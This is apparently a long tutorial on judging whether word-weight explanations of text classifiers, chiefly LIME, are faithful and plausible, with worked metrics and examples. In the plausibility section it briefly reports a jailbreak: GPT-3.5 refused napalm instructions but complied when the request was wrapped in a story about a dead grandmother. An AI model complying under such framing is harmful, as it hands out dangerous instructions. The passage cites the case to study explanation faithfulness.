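# Evaluating explanations of text classifiers: faithfulness and plausibility

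## What an explanation of one decision is, and the two questions to ask of it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, and social networks use them to flag posts for review. Most of the accurate ones combine so many numbers that nobody can tell from the program itself why it made a decision. A local explanation describes why a classifier made its decision on one text. It is commonly a short list of terms, which are words or short phrases from the text, each with a weight. The sign of the weight shows whether the term counted for or against the class, and its size shows how much.

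Anyone who wants to rely on such a list has to ask whether its terms drove the decision (faithfulness) and whether a person would accept them as reasons for the class (plausibility). The answers can differ, as an early and often repeated example shows.

### An accurate list that looks absurd

20 Newsgroups is a collection of posts from internet discussion groups that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. In April 2016 one of the inventors of LIME, a widely used explanation method, trained a classifier to separate its Christian posts from its atheist ones. According to the blog post *LIME*, the classifier, a random forest that pooled the results of 500 decision trees, labelled 92.4% of the test posts correctly. For one correctly labelled atheist post, LIME listed six terms, including "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP". These words come from the header that newsgroup software attaches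 to a message and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 21.6% of the training posts, and only two of those were Christian. The test posts had the same quirk, so it could not be detected from the accuracy figure.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this post to show how to read a weight. The classifier gave "atheism" a probability of 0.58, and "Posting" had a weight of 0.15 towards that class. Removing the word should therefore lower the probability to 0.58 − 0.15 = 0.43 and change the decision to "Christian". The 0.43 is a forecast based on LIME's weight. Measuring the real effect requires deleting the word and running the classifier again. The blog post reports such a check for two other header words, "Host" and "NNTP". Removing both brought the probability close to the forecast of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

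So the list was roughly right about the classifier, and the classifier was bad. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) measured how bad such a classifier can be. They trained a different type, a support vector machine, on the same two groups, and it too picked up the header words. Its accuracy was 94% on held-out newsgroup posts but 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, half from each side, where guessing would give 50%.

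LIME gets its weights by deleting words at random, recording the classifier's output and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, another common method, builds on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It gives each word the average of what that word adds to the prediction over all combinations of the other words. Gradient methods use the internals of a neural network to calculate how strongly its output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. LIME and SHAP are still in everyday use; *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) cites both as typical ways to explain a model after training. Language models can also list the words that supposedly mattered to their answers, and the same two questions apply to those lists.

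### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier asked only for local fidelity, which means that an explanation must match how the classifier behaves on slightly altered versions of the text, but need not hold for other texts. For example, the word "Posting" can decide the class of one post and have no effect on the class of another.

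The two wordings differ more than they seem to. Anyone can observe a classifier's behaviour by feeding it altered texts, but a "reasoning process" can't be observed that way, and it is not obvious what would count as one in a program. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use stand-in tests, each with its own assumptions, and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. For a list of terms, the workable definition of faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the classifier does on this text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) adopt nearly the same wording in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

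Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an explanation is a simplification, so it must lose information, and a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. Researchers had been producing such counterexamples for one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive and asked for graded measures for judging whether a method is faithful enough for a given classifier, task or group of texts.

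An explanation can be faithful even when the classifier's decision is wrong, because a wrong decision also has causes, and a faithful explanation lists them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep correct labels out of any test of faithfulness. They also want to exclude human opinion of the explanation, because people who understood the classifier well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one.

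### Plausibility

*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) defines an explanation as plausible if most people who see it agree that it explains the prediction well. Someone could apply this definition with a questionnaire, but "explains the prediction well" is ambiguous. An engineer who knows about newsgroup headers may find that "Posting" explains the prediction well, yet still call it a terrible reason for thinking that somebody is an atheist. Graders need to know which judgement they are making. For a list of terms, the more useful judgement is whether the terms are good reasons for calling the text atheist, spam or abusive.

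The answer depends on who is asked. Gomes and colleagues expect four groups to want different explanations: the engineers who build a system, specialists in its subject, the people it affects, and lawmakers and insurers.

### The four combinations

Since a list may have either property without the other, there are four cases. The examples in the lower row are invented.

| | People accept the terms as reasons | People reject them |
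|---|---|---|
| The terms drive the decision | "channel!" in a YouTube comment that a classifier labelled spam | "Posting" in the atheist newsgroup post |
| The terms do not drive the decision | "God" and "belief" for the same atheist post, although deleting them leaves the probability at 0.58 | "the" and "of" for that post, although deleting them changes nothing either |

The spam case is a worked example from Gomes and colleagues. The comment read "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". In the altered versions they show, the probability of spam was 0.99 whenever "channel!" was present and 0.17 whenever it was missing. Most people would also point to the invitation to visit somebody's channel as the reason the comment is spam.

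Jacovi and Goldberg regard the plausible but unfaithful list as possibly the worst of the four. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual grounds. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give a hypothetical medical example. A language model estimates a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists blood counts and hormone levels, but the estimate depends on the day of the week of the appointment. The physician finds the stated reasons sensible and does not investigate further.

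Agarwal and colleagues also report a real exchange with GPT-3.5. The model refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It complied when the same request was wrapped in a story about a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. They infer that the word "napalm" had not been the basis of the refusal. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because a local explanation covers only one text. The word may well have caused the refusal of the short request but had too little influence to cause one in the long, sentimental story. Deleting it from the short request would have been a more direct test.

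An unfaithful explanation can help people do a task better, so better performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlighted words, which look nicer than the punctuation, and make better decisions, even though neither kind of highlight reflects how the classifier works.

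A faithful list contains the words a system used but does not show how it used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems in which one component selects some words of a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are faithful by construction, since the classifying component receives nothing else. But when they trained a separate program on only the positions of the selected words, it could often predict the system's decision better than chance. For one such system, it was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance was 50%. This does not prove that the system used the positions, but if it did, a reader who considered only the words themselves would misunderstand how it reached its decision.

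### Who needs which

A developer mostly wants to find faults. Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper describes how a list of terms helps to distinguish two faults that need different repairs. The classifier either used the wrong part of the text, or used the right part but derived the wrong label from it. An unfaithful list leads the developer to look for the wrong fault. Plausibility matters here mainly because a strange term in a faithful list is often the first sign of a quirk in the training data. It is a poor target for training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared methods that use explanations to steer how a model learns, in a controlled setting where the model could exploit a shortcut, and found that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut.

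Faithfulness matters more than plausibility to an auditor. American lenders must send rejected applicants a notice stating the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the rules and their purpose require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. Credit models mostly use numerical data, but an auditor of a text classifier that screens job applications also needs the real reasons for its decisions. A reason that merely sounds acceptable doesn't help the auditor and may hide the problem the audit is meant to find.

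A content moderator with little time for each flagged post can use the plausibility of an explanation as a rough guide to whether the classifier is right. Schlegel and colleagues give the example of a post labelled misinformation. If the explanation is nonsensical, the label may be wrong too, and the moderator should look again. This works only if the explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, cites research in which people often found a language model's account of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong, and warns that users may catch fewer errors as a result.

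### Precision, recall, F1 and agreement beyond chance

Many tests compare the words an explanation lists with a reference set of words for the same text. Suppose the explanation lists six words, the reference set has four, and three words are in both.

- Precision is the share of the listed terms that are in the reference set: 3/6 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the reference set that the explanation lists: 3/4 = 0.75.
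- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.75/1.25 = 0.60.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which guards against explanations that score well by listing every word. If a post has 200 words and four of them are reference words, an explanation that lists all 200 has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.02. Its F1 is about 0.04, whereas a plain average of precision and recall would be 0.51.

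F1 is calculated the same way for any reference set, but a high score is evidence of faithfulness if the set contains words that the classifier is known to use, and of plausibility if it contains words that people marked as reasons for the class. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a reference set of the second kind, for which annotators highlighted the part of a text that could justify their decision. Schlegel and colleagues caution that overlap with human choices does not show whether the classifier used the words.

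When people do the marking or grading, it also matters how much they agree, and raw agreement overstates this because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each grade the same 100 lists as acceptable or not, each accepts 70, and they agree on 80. Two people who accepted 70% of the lists at random would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two reviewers, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

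### The order of work

The first step is to check that the explainer is stable. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can yield different lists, and an unstable list is not worth testing further. Faithfulness comes next, because people's opinion of an unfaithful list has no bearing on the classifier. People can then judge plausibility directly, or the list can be compared with a reference set that people have made. A term like "Posting" is informative only when both results are known. If it fails the faithfulness test, the explanation is at fault. If it passes, the developer should examine the classifier and its training data.

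## How LIME picks its terms, and what to check first

LIME uses only a classifier's probabilities for altered versions of the text, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals. Several settings affect the result, and some can change which terms LIME lists or reverse the sign of a weight.

### Deleting words and querying the classifier

LIME first lists the distinct words of the text. It then represents each version of the text as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each word that is present and 0 for each that is missing, so the original text is all ones. The classifier may use different quantities, such as the lists of numbers that represent words in a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues chose presence and absence for the explanation because people can understand them.

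The software makes each altered text by drawing a number s uniformly at random from 1 to m, the number of distinct words in the original, and deleting s of those words at random. It removes every occurrence of a deleted word. On average, an altered text lacks about half of the distinct words, and many altered texts are gibberish. The classifier gives each one a probability for the class.

Versions close to the original count for more. LIME measures closeness by the cosine distance between a version's row and the row of ones, which depends only on the share of words deleted:

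distance = 1 − √(1 − s/m)

proximity weight = exp(−distance² / (2ν²))

The kernel width, ν, controls how quickly the proximity weight falls as LIME removes more words. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. At that width, the weight is 0.98 for a version missing a tenth of the words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths.

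### Fitting the surrogate and choosing the terms

The surrogate is a linear model. It starts from a constant and adds one number for every word that is present:

surrogate's probability = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₘzₘ

Each z is the 1 or 0 for a word, and each b is that word's weight in the explanation. LIME chooses the b's that minimize the sum of squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the surrogate's, with each version's squared difference multiplied by its proximity weight. It also adds a small penalty for large b's, which has little effect with 5,000 versions and a few dozen words. If there are several classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each.

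A surrogate with a weight for every word is too long to read, so LIME keeps only the top terms. Ribeiro and colleagues selected them with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refitted the weights using only the selected words. According to its documentation, the current LIME package instead builds lists of up to six terms by adding one term at a time by default. For longer lists, it fits all the words once and takes those with the largest weights, positive or negative. The top six terms of a ten-term list may therefore differ from the list a user gets by asking for six.

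The documentation gives these defaults for text:

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of altered texts | 5,000 | More texts make the weights steadier but take longer |
| Kernel width | 25 | A small width counts almost only texts with few deletions; a large one counts all texts nearly equally |
| Number of terms | 10 | A longer list can follow the classifier more closely but is harder to read |
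| Repeated words | Treated as one term | Treating each occurrence separately lets a word matter in one place and not in another |

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could use LIME to explain a decision by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, querying the classifier with 5,000 altered texts. That many queries is a real expense if the classifier is a large language model whose provider charges for each one.

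### What the weights mean for simple classifiers

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) asked whether LIME's weights make sense even for classifiers that anyone can read directly. They analysed the default method for text, except for the step that selects the top terms. They proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of altered texts grows, and they derived a formula for those values.

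Their proof doesn't help in choosing how many texts to use, because it requires far more than short documents need in practice. The required number rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width. When they ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, the weights were close to those the formula gives.

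The simplest case is a classifier that outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME correctly gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. The weights are also additive, so if a classifier's output is the sum of the outputs of two simpler classifiers, each word's weight is the sum of its weights for those two. This helps with random forests, which average the outputs of many trees.

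When a classifier requires several words at once, LIME gives each required word a clearly higher weight than the rest. For a long text and a large kernel width, the formula gives a difference of about 0.5 for two required words and 0.3 for three.

Mardaoui and Garreau apply this to a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In terms of presence and absence, the output is

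food + (about × everything) − (food × about × everything)

With the approximate figures above, "food" gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each of the other two words gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. LIME identifies the right three words and ranks the most influential first. But if the review contains all three, deleting "food" changes nothing, because "about" and "everything" are enough for an output of 1. The weight of 0.7 is an average over versions of the review that lack many other words as well, so it can be a poor predictor of the effect of deleting a single word.

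They also examined linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection. When the kernel width is large, the weight LIME gives a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's classifier coefficient and its TF-IDF score. The factor exceeds 1 because the classifier rescales each text's vector of scores to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the others.

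These are good results for LIME, but they concern classifiers simple enough to need little explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex ones to future work. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### A three-word text that defeats a linear surrogate

Suppose a classifier reads "not bad film" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. Keeping or removing each of the three words gives eight versions, so all of them can be used instead of a random sample. In this example, each version counts once and has the same proximity weight.

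| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| bad film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| not film | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| not bad film | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With such a balanced set, the weight of a word is the average probability for the four versions that contain it minus the average for the four that don't. For "not" this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and it is also 0 for "film". The explanation is therefore that the text was classified as positive because of "not".

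The classifier handles the phrase well. Deleting "bad" from the full text leaves "not film" and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, but the surrogate predicts no change because it gives "bad" a weight of zero. In the classifier, "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 when "not" is missing and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is present. A linear surrogate has only one weight for "bad", so it averages the two effects to zero.

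R-squared, the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the classifier's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate is wrong by 0.2 on each of the eight versions, so its squared errors add up to 8 × 0.04 = 0.32. The squared deviations of the classifier's probabilities from their average of 0.45 add up to 0.50. R-squared is therefore only 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36, a warning that the surrogate misses almost two thirds of the variation.

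The problem remains in longer texts. The classifier's probability is 0.5 − 0.1 × not − 0.4 × bad + 0.8 × (not × bad). In a long text, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula adds about half of a pair's joint effect to each word's own effect, so "not" gets about −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and "bad" again gets about −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.

Giving the surrogate a separate term for the pair "not bad" does help, because it can then reproduce all eight probabilities exactly. ELI5, a Python library for inspecting classifiers, has another implementation of LIME called *TextExplainer*, which includes pairs of neighbouring words by default.

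### Does the surrogate fit?

The LIME package returns an R-squared value with each explanation, so it is easy to check. It also returns the surrogate's probability for the original text, which should be close to the classifier's. In the example, the surrogate gives 0.6 and the classifier gives 0.8. Many users see only the bar chart of terms, which doesn't show how well the surrogate fits.

That R-squared is slightly too high because it comes from the same altered texts that LIME used to choose the weights. A fairer check is to generate a new set of, say, 1,000 texts in the same way, run both the classifier and the surrogate on them, and calculate R-squared on those. If the value is low, the list may be too short, and a run with more terms will show whether it is. If the value stays low with every word included, the classifier is probably using something that a sum of single words can't express.

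ELI5 runs a check of this kind automatically. It reports how often the surrogate picks the same class as the classifier on held-out altered texts, and how far their probabilities differ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Its tutorial explains why a classifier assigned a newsgroup post about kidney stones to the medical group. The surrogate and the classifier agreed on the class for 98.6% of the altered texts, weighted by their closeness to the original post, and the divergence was 0.02.

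The tutorial then makes the method fail with an invented classifier, which assigns a text to the medical group if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation highlighted "medication" but could not include text length, since length is not a word. Agreement fell to 79% and the divergence rose to 0.33. Adding odd and even length to the surrogate's terms raised agreement to 100%.

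Another of their failures is more worrying because the scores barely show it. They trained a classifier on fragments of four or five characters, then explained its decision by deleting whole words, as is usual. Agreement was 92%, the divergence was again 0.02, and the highlighted words looked reasonable, although the classifier had never used whole words. Deleting only whole words can't reveal which part of a word matters. A good fit shows only that the surrogate imitates the classifier on text altered this way.

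Agreement on the class can also mislead. In a further test, the tutorial's altered texts differed from the original by at most three characters. The classifier still put nearly all of them in the medical group, so the surrogate got the class right 99.9% of the time, but the divergence was 0.71. When almost every text has the same class, a surrogate can predict that class without learning anything about the words. It is worth checking that the classifier's probabilities vary across the altered texts before trusting a high score.

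### Does a second run give the same list?

Random differences between runs matter most for terms near the bottom of the list, where a tiny change in weight decides which one gets the last place. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the proximity weights made the method fairly robust to this noise, but later experiments suggested it was less robust than they thought.

*S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from a tabular breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 altered cases and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

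*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) used LIME to explain decisions by three neural text classifiers, including BERT, and compared the lists of terms from its default of 5,000 altered texts with lists from other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity to the default list was 84% and 82% on two collections of shorter texts, but 71.5% on film reviews, which are longer. On the reviews, lists based on fewer than 4,000 altered texts were especially erratic. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that the weights approach fixed values as the number of altered texts grows, so these differences are mostly sampling noise, which more altered texts should reduce. Burger and colleagues point out that an earlier study used only 500, which made LIME look less stable than it is at its default.

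A simple check is to run LIME ten times with different random seeds, which determine the words it deletes, and compare the top terms. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of terms they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of six terms with four in common have an overlap of 4/8 = 0.50. *LEMON* (2021), a study of programs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, used a version of this measure that takes the size of the weights into account. It generated each explanation with two seeds and averaged the overlap over a sample of decisions. It also notes that cutting a list to its top terms makes a method look less stable than one that reports a weight for every term.

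With ten runs, one can also count how often each term appears. A term in all ten lists is worth testing further, while a term in only four should be dropped or checked again with 20,000 altered texts. Fixing the seed doesn't replace these repeated runs, because it makes the software print the same list every time even if a different seed might have produced another.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) shows that a stable list of words can still be hard to interpret. The researchers trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from individual words, to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. It was 92% accurate. They then ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts and recorded the top three words. For one post, the words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. The researchers considered these words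 relevant and a reason to find the classifier credible. For the other post, most of the words had no obvious connection with either subject. In a second pair of newsgroups, about atheism and Christianity, the list of six words varied between runs, and many of the words that appeared often were uninformative.

Zhang and colleagues count this difference between posts as a form of uncertainty in LIME, but the classifier may really have relied on uninformative words for the second post, because they had kept common words like "the" in the data. They could have settled this by comparing LIME's terms with the probabilities that a naive Bayes classifier stores for every word in each class, but they don't report doing so. The credible list is also less convincing than it looks, because two of its three words relate more to who was posting than to the subject. Sternlight was the surname of a regular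 participant in the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider. Stability across 100 runs shows that the list is reproducible but not that its terms are right, since the surrogate for "not bad film" would also come out the same every time.

### Does the kernel width decide the answer?

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width and are not satisfied with the default of 25. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 10 and a positive one above 20. Someone who used only the default would have confidently reported that the word supported the class.

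Kernel width strongly affects the proximity weights. A version of the text with half of its words missing has a weight of 0.50 at the default width, 0.01 at a width of 10, and 0.96 at a width of 100. With a narrow kernel, LIME therefore mainly estimates the effect of removing a few words, while with a wide one it estimates the average effect of words in fragments of the text. Both are reasonable things to estimate, but the results can differ.

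"Not bad film" shows this on a small scale. If LIME draws the versions in its usual way and applies its default proximity weights, "not" gets about 0.37, "bad" 0.07 and "film" −0.14, and R-squared rises to 0.64. "Film" now seems to count against "positive", though it never affects the classifier. This happens because, of the three versions with one word missing, only "not bad" lacks "film", and it has the highest probability. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.7, deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4, and deleting "film" has no effect. A very narrow kernel would give little weight to anything but these single deletions.

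A narrow kernel makes the weights noisier, because few of the random versions are close enough to the original to have any influence. But Zhang and colleagues found that one helped with artificial data where different features mattered in different regions. With LIME's default spread, the explanations mostly picked up features that mattered for the data as a whole. When they reduced the spread to a tenth for one case, LIME found the three features that mattered there.

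A user can repeat the explanation at kernel widths of 10, 25 and 100, with enough altered texts to keep each list of terms stable. If a term's weight has the same sign at all three widths, the term is fairly safe to rely on. If the sign changes, the word's effect probably depends on other words, and no single number describes it.

### Altered texts written by a language model

Other researchers have tried to improve the altered texts. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, object that LIME's altered texts contain only parts of the original sentence. These parts may be incoherent, which is also a problem for tests that remove words, and the classifier may put nearly all of them in one class, so the surrogate learns little about where the classifier's decision changes. Deleting a word can also show that it matters, but not which other word would have changed the decision.

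LLiMe replaces LIME's random deletions with sentences written by a large language model. These sentences may contain words that the original lacked, and the classifier's predictions guide the writing so that the set includes examples of every class. LLiMe then fits a surrogate as before. It also suggests edits that would change the classifier's decision, and these are often more useful to a developer than a list of weights.

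The drawback is that a rewritten sentence usually differs from the original in several ways at once. Suppose the original is "The acting was terrible" and the language model writes "The performances were wonderful". The probability of "positive" rises, but the surrogate can't separate the effect of "wonderful" from that of "performances". LIME's crude random deletions avoid this problem because every word is equally likely to be deleted, which separates the words' effects over thousands of versions. But if a language model tends to change "acting" whenever it changes "terrible", the surrogate may show a connection between "acting" and the prediction that comes from the language model rather than the classifier.

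Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, make a similar objection and offer a competing method, LLiMe, that controls which words change. They compared it with LIME on 50 texts from each of three collections, measuring how well each method's weights ranked words that people had marked as reasons above the others. A random order would score 0.5. On film reviews, LLiMe scored 0.44 and LIME 0.51. LLiMe did better on ungrammatical sentences, where deleting words makes everything ungrammatical, with 0.39 against 0.26. It also scored higher on abusive posts, 0.48 against 0.34, but produced no valid explanation for 86% of them, probably because the language model refused to write abuse. These scores measure plausibility, so they don't show which method is more faithful, and all but one are below chance. The missing explanations are a more useful finding for content moderators, since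 abusive posts are the ones that most need explaining.

Generating text with a large language model takes far more compute than deleting words, but LLiMe can still take less overall if the classifier also needs a lot of compute. Mihaila and colleagues report that LLiMe's inventors recommend only about 30 texts per explanation, which saves thousands of classifier queries. With so few texts, the check on held-out texts is essential, because a linear surrogate with 30 word weights and a constant can match 30 probabilities perfectly, with an R-squared of 1, even if the words have nothing to do with them.

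## Removing the terms, and keeping only the terms

The surrogate must fit well and the list of terms must be stable, but this doesn't show that the terms drive the classifier's decision. To test that, one alters the terms in the text, runs the classifier again and measures how much the probability of the predicted class changes. The test works for a list from any explanation method and needs only the classifier's output.

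### Two deletions and a random baseline

Suppose a classifier labels an email as spam and an explanation lists three terms. An engineer runs the classifier on the full email and three altered versions.

| Version of the email | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.92 |
| Without the three listed terms | 0.35 |
| Only the three listed terms | 0.81 |
| Without three random words | 0.85 |

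Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the listed terms are removed, here 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. Sufficiency is the fall when only those terms remain, here 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name. The random baseline for comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, so removing the listed terms had about eight times the effect of removing random words.

Without a baseline, 0.57 would be hard to judge, because deleting any three words from a very short email could ruin it. A single random draw may include an important word, so averaging ten or more draws is better.

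Sufficiency needs its own baseline, which is the score from keeping only three random words. Suppose the classifier gives another email a 0.95 probability of "not spam", and gives an empty text 0.90. Almost any three words will leave the probability near 0.90, so even a worthless list will have an excellent sufficiency of about 0.05. The random baseline will also be about 0.05, which shows that the list does no better than random words.

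The two measures detect different faults. For "not bad film", the text that a linear surrogate failed on, LIME gave a non-zero weight only to "not". Deleting "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is a high 0.7. But "not" alone gives a probability of only 0.4, so sufficiency is a poor 0.4, which suggests that the list lacks something. The reverse happens when a text contains redundant evidence. If an email contains both "prize" and "winner" and either is enough for a spam label, a list with only "prize" has good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness.

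Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the terms, which suggests the list is a poor explanation. Negative sufficiency means it became more confident with only the terms.

### How ERASER introduced the pair

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted both measures from earlier work and made them part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Since many explanation methods give every token (a word or piece of a word) a weight, they had to decide where to cut the list. One answer was to take as many tokens as people had marked, on average, in that dataset. The other was to average over several lengths: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They called this average AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, after a similar measure for image classifiers:

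AOPC comprehensiveness = (1 / (B + 1)) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top tokens up to bin k)], for k = 0 to B

Here p is the probability of the predicted class, x is the full text and B is the number of lengths. AOPC sufficiency replaces the second probability with the probability given only the top tokens. At k = 0 nothing is removed, so the first term of comprehensiveness is zero. Suppose the falls in probability at the five lengths are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70. They add up to 1.80, and dividing by six gives 0.30. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by five, which gives 0.36 for the same explanation. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the formula and the lengths match.

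DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention, the weights with which some neural networks combine information from different words. Their random baseline was an average of ten runs. These are the AOPC scores for LIME:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
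| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

LIME beat the random baseline on both measures in all seven datasets, and beat gradients and attention on both measures in six. The test may favor LIME slightly because it deletes words, as LIME does. Attention's sufficiency on e-SNLI was 0.58, which was worse than the random baseline.

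Scores in the table should not be compared directly across datasets. LIME's sufficiency is much worse on e-SNLI (0.39) than on film reviews (0.09), but the average e-SNLI text has only 16 tokens, so the shortest lists contain one token at most, while the average film review has 774. In the last two rows, the classifiers were poor, with F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.43, and removing words made little difference, whichever words were removed.

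Those classifiers are now old, but researchers still use the measures. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied them to LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also needs only the classifier's output. They tested five language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, with 200 texts from each and three random seeds. When they removed some of a model's attention layers to reduce the computation it needed, the explanations often became less faithful, sometimes with no change in the model's accuracy. So anyone who compresses a classifier should repeat the removal tests, even if it is as accurate as before.

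### The claim that each measure tests

A list of terms can be read as several different claims about the classifier, and Shanklin and colleagues group the measures by the claim they test. Some test whether the decision depends on the terms, some test whether the terms alone support it, and some test whether the weights correspond to the changes in output. In the table, R stands for the listed terms.

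| Measure | Formula | Claim about the classifier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | p(x) − p(x without R) | The decision depends on these terms | Higher |
| Sufficiency | p(x) − p(R alone) | These terms are enough for the decision | Lower |
| AOPC | Average of either one over several list lengths | The most important terms come first | As for the measure averaged |
| Decision flip, top term | 1 if removing the top term changes the class, otherwise 0 | The decision hangs on this one term | 1 |
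| Decision flip, fraction | Smallest share of tokens, removed from the top down, that changes the class; 1 if none does | The decision hangs on a few top terms | Lower |
| Infidelity | Average of (sum of removed terms' weights − fall in p)² | The weights predict how far the probability falls | Lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the sum of removed terms' weights and the fall in p, over random sets of equal size | Larger weights go with larger falls | Higher |

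Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the weights themselves, while the other measures use only the choice or order of terms. "Not bad film" shows how these two differ. LIME gave its three words weights of 0.3, 0 and 0, but deleting them one at a time lowers the probability by 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Infidelity is

((0.3 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.11

which corresponds to a typical error of 0.33, the square root of 0.11. The correlation is nevertheless 0.82, because the largest weight belongs to the word with the largest effect. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the correlation at 0.82 but raise infidelity to 1.82. Infidelity therefore suits LIME and SHAP, whose weights are in units of probability. It is unfair to methods whose weights are on some other scale, unless one rescales them first.

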